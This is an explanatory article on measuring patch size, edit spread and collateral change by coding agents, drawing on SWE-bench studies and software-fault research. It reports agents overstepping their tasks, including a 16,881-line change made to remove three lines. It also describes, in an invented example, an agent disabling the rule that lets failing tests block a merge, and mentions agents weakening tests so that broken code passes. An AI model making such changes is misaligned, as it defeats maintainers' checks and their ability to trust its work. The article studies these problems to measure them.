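# Patch size and edit locality as measures of collateral change by coding agents

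## Patches, reference patches and what counts as collateral change

A coding agent is a software system in which a language model reads a program's source code, edits it and runs commands to carry out a task described in plain language. Such agents sometimes change much more than the task requires. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent was asked to remove three lines of dead code (code the program never uses) and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. Developers compared the result to a "buffer overflow", a fault in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it.

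Tian and colleagues chose that case to illustrate a study of refactorings mixed into other work, so it doesn't show how common such runaway changes are. In their other, more ordinary example, an agent asked to raise a timeout in a test that failed now and then also added a good deal of defensive code. The project's developers replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum", and wanted the extra code removed before the patch could go ahead.

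In both cases the size of the change was enough to raise suspicion, and a script can measure size without analyzing what the program does. A patch footprint is the extent of a change, counted in files, directories, lines or hunks (blocks of adjoining changed lines). Edit locality is how close the edits are to each other and to the code that the task concerns. Collateral change is a change that the task neither asked for nor needed and that the person responsible for the code would not want. It is less clear that footprint and locality reveal collateral change than the case of the three dead lines suggests, because patches also grow for good reasons.

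### How a change enters a codebase

A coding agent's work often begins with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository, which stores the program's files (its codebase) and their earlier versions. It searches the files, edits some of them, and may run the program before it stops. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) defines the patch as the difference between the files before the agent starts and after it stops. The patch therefore excludes any script that the agent writes and later deletes, and anything it does outside the repository.

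The program diff computes the difference between two files. *Comparing and Merging Files*, the manual for GNU's version, describes that difference as a series of lines deleted, inserted or changed. Counts of changed lines usually treat a rewritten line as one deletion plus one addition, so a fix that rewrites one line counts as two changed lines.

A hunk is one contiguous block of changed lines. Diff finds hunks by looking for lines that the old and new files share, and often it can match them up in more than one way. In an example from the GNU manual, a file with the lines a, b, c becomes c, b, a. If diff matches c in the two files, the patch deletes a and b above it and adds b and a below it. If diff matches b instead, the patch replaces a with c above it and c with a below it. Both patches have four changed lines in two hunks, but they mark different lines as changed. A patch therefore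 shows one way to turn the old file into the new one, which may differ from the edits the agent made.

A commit is a change that a developer or agent has recorded in the repository's history, with a short message. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review. Reviewers then merge it into the main codebase, ask for revisions or reject it. Most projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results. Under continuous integration, a server runs the test suite automatically on every pull request, and developers can configure it to block the merge if a test fails.

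### Developer patches and SWE-bench Verified

Researchers usually judge an agent's patch by comparing it with a person's fix for the same issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this possible on a large scale with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been reviewed and merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks. The human-written fix in each task is the developer patch, which papers often call the "gold" patch.

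Developer patches in this collection are mostly small, averaging 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files, in codebases that average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. But sizes vary widely, with the largest patch changing 5,888 lines, so no single line count could separate normal from excessive changes across all these tasks.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three people checking each task. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests that will grade it. Its patch resolves the issue if the tests that failed before the developer's fix now pass, and if a further set of tests that passed both before and after that fix still pass. This second set partly guards against collateral change because it catches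 damage to other features, but only where those features have tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Reviewers had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce developer patches or details of the issue text from memory for some tasks. Researchers who study patches still use the benchmark because it supplies an issue, a human fix and a set of tests together. Memorisation may affect their measurements too, since a model that has memorised the developer patch can submit a near copy, and the small size of that copy would not be evidence that the model edits with restraint.

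Comparisons of patch size also depend on whether tests are counted. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the human-written code and the accompanying tests as separate parts of each benchmark sample. If a study counts the tests in the agent's patch but only the code in the developer's, the agent will look wasteful simply because it wrote tests.

### Five kinds of change

A patch can mix four kinds of change that deserve different treatment. A required change is one the task cannot be completed without. A supporting change is good practice but does not affect whether the program now behaves correctly. Examples are a new test that would catch a fixed bug if it came back and a corrected paragraph of documentation. A harmless extra does not contribute to the task, but the person responsible for the code would not mind it. An unwanted change is neither requested nor necessary, and that person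 would reject it if they noticed it.

The remaining kind is part of a valid alternative fix. An agent may solve the problem differently from the developer, and its solution may need lines that have no counterpart in the developer patch. OpenAI gives an example from the Python tool pylint, where the developer's pull request added a function named get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, but the tests import the function by it, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Comparing patches can likewise misclassify a valid difference as a defect.

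An extra change is collateral only if it is unwanted, which depends on someone's preferences and often can't be determined from the code. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports that, for one pairing of agent and model, 206 of 282 patches still contained test scripts, debugging scripts or, in some cases, a written summary of the fix. Including those files raised the median patch size from 8 changed lines to 139. Maintainers would differ on whether to simply delete such files or send back the whole pull request.

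Software can sort edits into cruder categories. Goel and colleagues use code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits that don't change the program's logic, such as comments and formatting. These categories help, but a single category can contain more than one of the five kinds. For example, a test edit may add a useful check (supporting) or weaken an existing one so that broken code passes (unwanted).

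### An invented example

An invented example shows how the kinds of change can occur together. A website displays its items in pages, and a user files an issue saying that the page-count function returns one page too few. With 41 items at 20 to a page, the function returns 2 instead of 3 because it rounds down. The developer patch replaces the line that rounds down with one that rounds up and adds an eight-line test, for a total of 10 changed lines in 2 files.

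The agent's patch contains the same fix and test, plus other changes, for a total of 42 changed lines (30 added, 12 deleted) in 5 files.

| Part of the agent's patch | File | Added | Deleted | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix | src/pagination.py | 1 | 1 | Required |
| Input validation | src/pagination.py | 10 | 0 | Harmless extra or unwanted |
| New test | a file in tests/ | 8 | 0 | Supporting |
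| Helper function renamed | src/utils.py | 6 | 6 | Harmless extra or unwanted |
| Same renaming, where the helper is in use | src/views.py | 4 | 4 | Harmless extra or unwanted |
| One line replaced | continuous-integration file | 1 | 1 | Unwanted |

The input validation rejects bad values, such as a negative page size, with an error message. The code's owner might welcome that, or might know of another program that relies on the old behaviour. The renaming, which accounts for 20 of the 42 changed lines, is a refactoring, a restructuring of code that is not supposed to change what it does. It does no damage if the agent has updated every use of the old name, but it breaks any program outside the repository that still calls the helper by that name.

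The edit to the continuous-integration file stops a failing test from blocking a merge. Resolving a complaint about page counts doesn't require this, and few owners would agree to it if they noticed. It is the clearest collateral change in the patch, and it changes two lines, the same number as the fix.

The agent and the developer repaired the function in the same way, so no line here belongs to a valid alternative fix. If the agent had instead imported a rounding-up function from Python's standard library, it would have added an import line at the top of the file. The developer patch has no such line, but the agent's repair would fail without it.

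### Why the earlier version is not enough

Comparing the repository before and after an agent's work counts the requested repair along with any collateral change. For the invented patch, the total is 42 changed lines. An agent that did nothing would get the best possible score, zero, without fixing the bug. An agent that made only the fix would score two, the same as an agent that made only the continuous-integration edit.

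The earlier version of the code is a sufficient reference when no change is needed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developer's patch, and then gave agents the issue as though it were still open. They ignored edits to tests, comments and documentation, and counted any other edit as undesirable. The five models they tested made such edits in 35 to 65% of cases. This way of counting is still a convention, because an edit that improved on the developer's fix would also count against the agent.

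Ordinary tasks require a change, so the comparison with the earlier version also needs an estimate of how much change the task required. The part of the patch beyond that estimate is its excess. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) use the term over-editing for a model's tendency to rewrite code beyond what a bug fix requires. Over-editing concerns the amount of change, so an argument is needed to connect it to collateral change, which depends on what the owner wants.

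### Three premises

That argument has three premises:

1. A task has a smallest adequate change.
2. Someone can estimate that change.
3. What exceeds it is unwanted.

The first depends on what "adequate" means. If a patch is adequate whenever the tests pass, and the only test uses 41 items, then the page-count function could simply return 3. That patch changes two lines, as few as the real fix, but it is useless. Goel and colleagues therefore treat a minimum as relative to a stated check. They also note that finding the smallest patch would mean searching through combinations of edits whose number grows exponentially, which is infeasible in a real repository. A vague task description may also have several smallest changes, one for each way of reading it. OpenAI's reviewers flagged underspecified descriptions in 38.3% of the original SWE-bench tasks they screened. SWE-bench Verified leaves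 out the worst of these, but the issues that agents meet in daily use have had no such screening.

The developer patch is the usual estimate of the change a task requires, but it can be too large. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a pull request to the mathematics library sympy that repaired three separate issues, while the description given to the agent covers only one. An agent that fixed only that issue would produce a patch that looks small by comparison, and an agent that also made some needless edits might still change less than the developers did. Goel and colleagues point out that developers also write code that the tests do not need. Zhu and colleagues instead damage working code in a controlled way, so that they know the minimal repair beforehand, while Goel and colleagues remove an agent's edits one at a time and rerun the tests. These methods define the minimum differently,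 so a patch can be excessive by one and not by another.

The third premise is the weakest. Goel and colleagues observe that people widely read large agent patches as over-editing, although size does not show whether the extra edits were necessary. In the invented example, the excess is 32 lines when the developer patch is used as the estimate. If the owner welcomes the validation and does not mind the renaming, 2 of those lines are collateral change, but all 32 are if the owner wanted neither. The patch is the same in both cases, so any measure computed from it alone is also the same.

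A patch can also match the developer's in size and still make collateral changes. Suppose the agent had left out the validation and the renaming, written a six-line test instead of the eight-line one, and kept its edit to the continuous-integration file. Its patch would have 10 changed lines, the same as the developer's, but failing tests would still have stopped blocking merges. A line count would miss this change, though a file count would show that the agent touched three files and the developer two.

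## Counting files and lines

Studies of agent patches count files and lines in several ways, so the same patch can look large on one count and small on another. Most studies divide the agent's count by the developer's, and the ratio depends heavily on what each count includes.

### Total changes, net changes, files and hunks

If a patch adds *a* lines and deletes *d* lines, its total changes are *a* + *d* and its net changes are *a* − *d*, the number of lines by which the codebase grows. Edited files are those that the patch changes, creates or deletes.

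In the invented example, the agent's patch adds 30 lines and deletes 12 across 5 files, giving 42 total changes and +18 net changes. The number of hunks, or blocks of adjoining changed lines, depends on where those lines are. The patch has 5 hunks if the edits in each file form one block, and 14 if the fix is separate from the validation and each of the ten renamed lines is its own block.

The net change in lines can be small even when an agent edits a lot of code. The renaming contributes 20 lines to the total and nothing to the net figure, because every new line replaces an old one. An agent could also delete a 50-line function and add an unrelated one of the same length, and the net change would be zero.

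Studies also differ in what they count as a line. A patch file includes some unchanged lines around each edit to show where it belongs, and Git includes three on each side by default. The developer patches that Jimenez and colleagues collected average 74.5 lines, of which 32.8 are additions or deletions. Counting hunks, the separate blocks of changed lines in a patch, also requires a rule about unchanged lines. Goel and colleagues merge two blocks if no more than one unchanged line separates them, and they count a new file as a single block.

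### Renames, moved code, formatting and generated files

Some edits produce counts that have little to do with how much an agent did. The changes in this table are invented.

| Change | Total changes | Net changes | Files | Hunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a 300-line file, and Git recognises the renaming | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rename the same file, and Git does not recognise it | 600 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
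| Move a 40-line function to the far end of a long file | 80 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Put 20 lines of Python under a new condition | 41 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add one library, and the lockfile gains 200 lines | 201 | +201 | 2 | 2 or more |

Git infers renames by comparing file contents when it prepares a diff, because it doesn't store them. If a researcher turns off rename detection, or if the agent rewrote most of the file while renaming it, the patch shows one whole file deleted and another added.

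Moving code also inflates the line count, because a line-based diff records a move as a deletion and an addition. Moving a 40-line function past a longer block of code counts as 80 changed lines. If the function only swaps places with a 10-line neighbour, the total is 20, because the shortest diff deletes and re-adds the neighbour instead.

In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition or a loop, so placing 20 existing lines under a new condition means re-indenting all of them. A diff counts this as 41 changed lines, 20 removed and 21 added. Diff programs can ignore spacing, which would reduce the count to one, but they would then show no change if an agent moved a line out of a loop by changing its indentation. Goel and colleagues use a safer test. They classify a Python edit as formatting or comments only when the program's parsed structure, ignoring docstrings, stays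 the same.

A lockfile records the exact version of every library a program uses, including the libraries those libraries need. A package manager writes it, so a one-line edit by the agent can produce hundreds of changed lines in the patch. Other generated files can make the count too small. Some build tools put an entire compressed script on one line, so any change to that script counts as two changed lines, one deleted and one added.

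Researchers can leave such files out by type, but this may also remove edits that matter. Goel and colleagues put lockfiles in the same class as files in YAML, the format projects usually use for their continuous-integration settings. A count of code alone would therefore reduce the invented patch from 42 lines to 32. It would leave out the eight-line test and the patch's clearest collateral change, the two lines that stop failing tests from blocking merges.

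### Tests in the developer patch

Raw counts are hard to compare across tasks because tasks need different amounts of work. In *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark drawn from two versions of SWE-bench, the developer patches average 187 lines for feature requests and 82 for bug fixes. Researchers therefore divide the agent's count by the developer's count for the same task. They often report the result as a percentage difference, where 0% means the counts are equal and +100% means the agent's count is twice the developer's.

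In the invented example, the developer wrote a two-line fix and an eight-line test. The agent's excess depends on which patches keep their tests.

| Tests included in | Agent's lines | Developer's lines | Total changes | Edited files | Net changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches | 42 | 10 | +320% | +150% | +125% |
| Neither patch | 34 | 2 | +1,600% | +300% | undefined |
| The agent's patch only | 42 | 2 | +2,000% | +400% | undefined |

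The net figure is undefined in two rows because the developer's fix adds one line and deletes one, which makes the divisor zero. Leaving tests out of both patches is fair, but it gives a much higher percentage than keeping them in both, because the agent and the developer wrote the same test, which made up most of the developer's patch.

SWE-bench separates tests from other changes by file path. Jimenez and colleagues took the diff of each merged pull request and moved every file whose path contains a word such as "test" or "testing" into a test patch. Everything else, including documentation and settings, became the developer patch. The rule sometimes misclassifies files. For example, the web framework Django ships testing tools to its users in a directory called "test", so a change to those tools would count as a test even though they are part of the product.

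Comparing the benchmark's developer patch with everything the agent submitted is therefore the same kind of comparison as the one behind the +2,000% figure. It leaves out the developers' test patches, which average 31.8 lines in *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of test writing built from the same data. That is about as long as the developer patches themselves.

### A survey of 28 repair systems

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of patch size so far, covers 28 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. It includes only the latest version of each system, except for SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, which appears in five versions that use different language models. For each issue a system resolved, the study divided the agent's count by the developer's, then averaged these ratios for each system. It did not remove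 tests or bug-reproduction scripts from the agents' patches.

| Measure | Median system, relative to the developer patch | Systems below the developer patch |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | +121.78% | 0 of 28 |
| Net changes | +80.91% | 3 of 28 |
| Edited files | +13.06% | 5 of 28 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | +43.99% | 6 of 28 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no conditions or loops has a complexity of one, and each condition or loop adds one. Luo and colleagues measured how much each patch changed the complexity of the files it edited. In the invented example, the developer's fix adds no complexity, while each condition in the agent's input validation adds one.

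According to the survey's text, all 28 systems exceed the developer patch on all four measures, but its per-system results support this only for total changes. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose what to do next, had the smallest excess in total changes, at 17.62%. Its net changes were 16.25% lower than the developers', and it edited 2.61% fewer files.

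The small excess in files suggests that most systems put their additional lines into about as many files as the developers edited. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), which similarly compares agent and developer patches, warns that equal counts do not show that two patches change the same files or share a design.

Net changes and complexity are weaker evidence than total changes because both can be zero or negative. If the developer shortened the code by 10 lines and the agent lengthened it by 20, the ratio is −2, and the agent's net change appears to be 300% below the developer's. Luo and colleagues define their ratio without a rule for such cases. The problem is clearest in another of their measures, Halstead time, which estimates programming effort from the operators and operands in the code. One system scored −14,812% on it, though no amount of effort can be more than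 100% below another.

### Why the largest figures mislead

The same system, from the company Zai with its GLM 4.6 model, had the largest excess in total changes, at +15,143%. Luo and colleagues checked the patches by hand and found edits to tests or reproduction scripts in 320 of the 341 that resolved their issue. Three other systems exceeded +1,000%, and between 79 and 100% of their resolved patches contained such edits. No other system in the survey had a share above 54%. For these four systems, the excess comes mostly from tests, which SWE-bench had removed from the developer patches, or from temporary scripts that a maintainer could delete.

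Tests and scripts do not explain all of the excess. Luo and colleagues found no tests or scripts in the resolved patches of five systems, yet those systems still changed 18 to 98% more lines than the developers did. This is better evidence of over-editing than the extreme figures, although the extra lines may include comments, documentation and valid alternative fixes.

Averaging the ratios also exaggerates the excess, because a patch can be at most 100% smaller than the developer's but can be larger by any amount. This asymmetry matters most when the developer patch is tiny. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that developer patches on SWE-bench Verified average only 13.3 lines in 1.20 files. When a fix has two lines, adding a 40-line reproduction script makes the agent's patch more than twenty times as large.

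Suppose an agent resolves ten issues. On nine of them it matches a 20-line developer patch exactly, and on the tenth it submits 42 lines where the developer changed two. There are several reasonable ways to summarise this record:

| Method | Agent's excess |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten ratios | +200% |
| Average of the logarithms of the ratios, converted back | +36% |
| All the agent's lines divided by all the developer's lines | +22% |
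| Median of the ten ratios | 0% |

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* uses logarithms, so a patch ten times too large and one ten times too small cancel out. Luo and colleagues average the ratios, which is the method most sensitive to the tenth issue. They then take the median across systems, which protects their headline figures from the four extreme systems but not from extreme patches within each system.

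### Iterative refinement and leaderboard rank

Luo and colleagues also looked for system features associated with larger patches. The largest difference was between systems that revise a candidate patch one or more times before submitting it (iterative refinement) and systems that don't. On average, total changes exceeded those in the developer patch by 406% with iterative refinement and by 96% without it. Systems ranked higher on the leaderboard also made larger patches, but the difference was smaller, with the top 12 exceeding the developer patch by 223% and the bottom 12 by 118%.

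These averages don't show how much the groups overlap. Luo and colleagues measure overlap with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random patch from one group is larger than a random patch from the other, minus the chance that it is smaller. A value of 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. For iterative refinement it is 0.21, so, ignoring ties, the patch from the system with refinement would be larger in about 60% of pairs. Even with this modest difference, the averages can differ fourfold if some patches in one group are enormous.

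The groups are also small. The averages agree with the survey's per-system results only if the four systems above +1,000% are left out, which leaves 24. Six of those make up the group with iterative refinement, and three of the six are SWE-agent with different models. The apparent effect of refinement could easily come from the prompts and tools that these three share. The significance tests compare individual patches, so their low p-values reflect the large number of patches more than the small number of systems that produced them.

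The difference by rank depends less on outliers. Among the same 24 systems, the median excess is 126% in the top half and 67% in the bottom half. But each system's average covers only the issues it resolved, and a stronger system resolves some that a weaker one does not. If those issues lead to longer patches, the stronger system will have a higher average even if both would write identical patches for the issues they both resolve. The systems also differ in their models, their instructions and the amount of code they show to the model. Luo and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causes. They still argue that the mechanisms that raise the success rate also make patches longer, and they use this to motivate a separate model that shortens patches afterwards.

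Two other design choices had weaker or less regular associations with patch size. Systems that write their edits in a structured format had smaller patches on average than systems that write a Git diff (+130% against +227%), but Cliff's delta was only 0.02. The average excess was 73% for systems that select code by its structure, such as whole functions or classes, 300% for systems that show the model a fixed window of lines, and 221% for systems that give it the full repository. Patch size therefore did not simply increase with the amount of context.

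*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that more capable models write larger patches. It compares models that all ran in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Before comparing patch sizes, it removes new files, non-Python files, and test edits from both the agent's patch and the developer's. The average ratio of agent to developer patch size remained high for every model but was largely unrelated to the share of issues the model resolved. The pattern by rank in the survey may therefore owe more to the agent programs, or to tests and scripts, than to the models' ability.

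### Older and newer models

Language models used to write shorter patches. In the original SWE-bench experiments, Jimenez and colleagues gave models the relevant files and asked for a patch in a single attempt, without letting them run the code. Claude 2 added or deleted 6.1 lines on average, compared with 17.8 for the developers, and resolved about 5% of the issues. They noted that the models tended to solve the stated problem as narrowly as possible, while many developer patches also made structural improvements. At that time, a patch smaller than the developer's was more often incomplete than free of unnecessary changes.

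Most of the models in Luo and colleagues' survey date from 2025 or earlier. Goel and colleagues measured 18 models, most of them newer, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All 18 ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. On the SWE-bench Verified issues that the models resolved, the size of their patches relative to the developer patch depended almost entirely on which lines were counted.

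| Lines counted | Median model, as a multiple of the developer patch | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 | 0.94 to 5.10 |
| Lines outside test files | 1.09 | 0.79 to 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72 to 1.36 |

The all-lines figure is +133%, close to the +122% of the older systems. However, 60% of the lines the agents changed were in test files, which SWE-bench had removed from the developer patch. When tests, documentation, settings, comments and formatting are excluded, 14 of the 18 models changed fewer lines than the developers. Claude Opus 5.5, which resolved the most issues, had a ratio of 0.82, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.85. The exceptions were three Gemini Flash models, at 1.32 to 1.36, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 1.15.

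The code-only ratios divide a model's total lines by the developers' total lines on the same issues, so long developer patches carry the most weight. One issue where the agent changed 100 lines and the developer changed 200 can offset excess lines on many small fixes. The median per-task ratio is 1.00, so on a typical issue the agent and the developer change about the same amount of code.

This seems to conflict with the high average ratio in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, which also excludes tests. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. That paper averages the ratios, so a tiny developer patch counts as much as a large one. It also counts comments and formatting, and it covers a different agent program and different models. Outliers are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the paper classes more than 15% of the patches as bloated for every model.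 Both sets of results would fit an agent that usually writes about as much as the developer but sometimes writes far more. Neither an average nor a median alone would describe such an agent well, and the occasional large patch matters more than the typical one to someone worried about collateral change.

Agents can look concise when developer patches are longer. Goel and colleagues counted blocks of changed code for two models on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 9.0 blocks per task, compared with 12.4 for the developers, and GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 9.0, compared with 12.5. The developers' patches on that benchmark contain a good deal of code that the tests don't require, so a smaller patch than theirs is only weak evidence that an agent avoided unnecessary changes.

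Except for the early Claude 2 figures, these comparisons with developers exclude patches that failed to resolve the issue, but users receive those patches too. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on a compiler-based framework for numerical computing, compares failed patches with successful ones. Failed patches changed more lines for every agent but one. The gap was widest for Codex 5.3, whose median patch changed 758 lines when it failed and 485 when it succeeded. Codex 5.3 also made a median of 13 separate edits in failed runs and 5 in successful runs, which suggests that it kept revising without success. Claude 4.7 also wrote longer patches when it failed but made slightly fewer edits, so its failed tasks may simply have needed larger changes.

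## How widely the edits are spread

A patch can change 40 lines inside one function, or four lines in each of ten files, all in different directories. Both patches have the same line count. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the coding agent of that name, therefore uses line counts to indicate a patch's size, and counts of hunks and files to indicate how many separate regions of the codebase it changed.

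Agents' edits can be more or less spread out than developers' edits. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that developer patches averaged about 2.5 hunks of 12.5 lines each, in 1.26 files. Agents with a fixed sequence of steps mostly edited a single file, so their edits were less spread out than the developers'. OpenHands, an agent that chooses its own steps, edited an average of 5.18 files in one set of runs and 1.57 in another, and it also added new files.

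### Directories and entropy

The simplest measure of spread is the number of directories that contain a changed file. Developers usually keep related files together, so a patch that touches many directories is more likely to cross from one part of the program into another. In the invented example, the developer's patch touches two directories, src and tests. The agent's patch touches three if the continuous-integration file is in a separate directory. The count does not depend on how many lines changed in each directory.

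Entropy also takes into account how many of the changed lines are in each file. If *p* is a file's share of all the changed lines in the patch, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the changed files and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when all the changes are in one file. For a patch to *n* files, it reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when every file has the same number of changed lines. The 40-line patch inside one function has an entropy of 0, and the one spread evenly over ten files has an entropy of 3.32 bits.

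The agent's patch in the invented example comes to 2.15 bits:

| File | Changed lines | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| src/pagination.py | 12 | 0.286 | 0.516 |
| src/utils.py | 12 | 0.286 | 0.516 |
| a file in tests/ | 8 | 0.190 | 0.456 |
| src/views.py | 8 | 0.190 | 0.456 |
| continuous-integration file | 2 | 0.048 | 0.209 |
| Total | 42 | 1 | 2.153 |

The developer patch changes two lines in one file and eight in another, which gives 0.72 bits. Much of the difference between the agent and the developer comes from the number of files. Dividing each figure by its maximum, log₂ *n*, gives 0.93 for the agent and 0.72 for the developer.

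Entropy is a poor guide to which edits are unwanted. Without the renaming, the agent's patch would have an entropy of 1.32 bits. Without the edit that stops failing tests from blocking merges, it would still have 1.97 bits, because that edit is only two lines long. Entropy can fall as a patch gets worse. If the agent added another 100 lines of needless validation to src/pagination.py, the entropy would drop to 1.13 bits, since most of the changed lines would be in one file.

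### File coverage and its reverse

Entropy doesn't account for which files needed to change. Two other measures use the developer's patch as an estimate of this. File coverage is the share of the files in the developer's patch that the agent also changed, which is 2/2 in the invented example. The reverse share is the share of the files the agent changed that are also in the developer's patch, which is 2/5 in the example.

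Of the two, only the reverse share falls when an agent edits extra files. An extra file adds to the agent's own total, which is the denominator of the reverse share. It doesn't affect file coverage, which counts only the developer's files, so an agent that edited every file in the repository would have perfect coverage. However, the reverse share doesn't fall when an agent misses necessary files. An agent that changed one of ten necessary files and nothing else would have a reverse share of 1/1 and coverage of 1/10.

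*MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, reports file coverage as File Recall. It also reports the share of the developer's edits that the agent matched in location, and the share it matched in both location and text. All three measures are fractions of the developer's patch, so an agent can add any number of unrelated edits without lowering its score. They can show whether an agent found the right places to edit, but not whether it made collateral changes.

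The treatment of tests also affects the reverse share. MemDev-Bench excludes tests from the developer's files. In the invented example, excluding them from the developer patch alone would lower the reverse share from 2/5 to 1/5, and excluding them from both patches would lower it to 1/4. File coverage would be 100% in every case.

A low reverse share may also mean that the agent found a valid fix in a different file. However, *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) warns that patches which pass the tests but change different files and functions from the developer's may break features that the tests don't cover. A reviewer could therefore reasonably start with the files outside the developer patch. In the invented example, these files contain the renaming and the continuous-integration edit, but not the input validation, which is in the same file as the fix.

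### Scattered changes and later defects

Research on human changes gives some reason to expect trouble from scattered edits. In *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, Hassan (2009) argued that when changes are spread across a system, developers lose track of its current state and so introduce faults. He tested this on six open-source projects, including the operating system FreeBSD and the database Postgres. He divided each project's history into bursts of changes separated by quiet periods of about an hour, and calculated the entropy of the changes in each burst. A file's score was the sum of the entropies of the bursts in which it changed. The most successful version of the score gave less weight to older bursts.

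Hassan used entropy scores from the second and third years of each project to predict how many bug fixes each directory would receive in the fourth and fifth. The squared prediction error was 18 to 42% lower than for predictions based on the number of past changes. Past faults were a better predictor than past changes, but entropy significantly outperformed past faults in four of the six projects. Hassan did not claim that scattered changes cause faults, since complicated code could lead to both.

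These results cover periods when many developers were working, so they are only indirect evidence about a single patch. Hassan also excluded bug fixes from the entropy calculation, partly because he expected them to be more scattered than other work. Bug fixes make up a large part of the benchmark tasks given to coding agents.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) collected more than 250,000 individual changes from six open-source and five commercial projects, and described each change by 14 factors. Four factors measured what they called diffusion: the number of subsystems (top-level directories), directories and files that the change touched, and its entropy. The others included the size of the change, whether it fixed a defect, and the developer's experience. For most projects, they identified the changes that had introduced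 defects by tracing the lines altered in each later bug fix back to the change that had last modified them.

Their statistical models found 64% of the changes that introduced a defect on average, but only 34% of the changes they flagged had introduced one. In the open-source projects, developers made about 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 introduced a defect. The models would flag 3.4 changes a day and be right about 1.3 of them. The flags might be good enough for deciding what to review first, but most were false alarms, even though the models used much more information than how widely a change was spread.

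The number of files was the most consistent of the diffusion measures, and changes that touched more files were riskier in both groups of projects. Kamei and colleagues dropped the number of directories because it was so closely correlated with the number of files. Entropy was less reliable, and in one commercial project, higher entropy was associated with lower risk after the model accounted for the other factors.

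The results also changed when they predicted risk per changed line, to reflect the effort of reviewing a long change. Risk was then lower for changes with higher entropy in the open-source projects, and for changes to more files in the commercial ones. This may be partly because changes to many files tend to be longer, and the calculation divides risk by length.

The defect-introducing changes that the models were most likely to miss included changes to few files. Missing such changes would also matter for collateral change, because an agent can disable a check by editing two lines in one file. Defects are also an imperfect stand-in for collateral changes, since a required edit can introduce a defect and an unwanted renaming can leave the code working correctly.

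Whether the edited places are related may matter more than how many there are. *On the Role of Developer’s Scattered Changes* cites a finding by Tufano and colleagues that commits that changed unrelated components, such as files in different subsystems, were more likely to introduce bugs than commits that changed closely related ones. Entropy doesn't measure this because it depends only on the number of changed lines in each file.

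### Separating a change into its tasks

In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) studied tangled commits, which serve more than one purpose, such as a bug fix and a renaming. They tried to work out automatically which edits belong together. To see how common tangling was, they first read more than 7,000 changes from five Java projects. Between 7 and 20% of bug fixes were tangled, depending on the project, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as "up to 15%". They labelled a change only when they had no doubt, which left most changes undecided. In JRuby, for example, they could label only 220 of 2,209 bug fixes. They therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds.

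To test a method for separating tangled changes, they needed examples with a known answer. As outsiders to the projects, they didn't trust themselves to split real tangled commits correctly, so they artificially combined changes that they had judged to each serve a single purpose. Each combination contained two, three or four changes made within 14 days of each other that a developer might plausibly have committed together. The changes had to affect nearby packages (Java's groupings of related code), affect files that developers had often changed together, or come one after the other from the same author.

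The method first breaks a combined change into operations, each of which adds or deletes a method (a function belonging to a class) or a call to one. For every pair of operations, it then calculates up to five signals of whether they belong to the same task:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| File distance | For operations in the same file, the number of lines between them relative to the file's length |
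| Package distance | For operations in different files, how far apart their packages are |
| Call-graph distance | How closely chains of method calls connect the two |
| Change coupling | How often developers changed the same files together in the past |
| Data dependency | Whether both operations read or write the same variable |

The rest of the procedure turns these signals into groups, which Herzig and Zeller call partitions:

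1. Combine the signals for each pair into a single confidence score.
2. Put each operation in a partition of its own.
3. Merge the two partitions with the highest score.
4. Recalculate the scores between the merged partition and the others, using the highest score between any operation in one and any operation in the other.
5. Repeat the merging until the required number of partitions remains.

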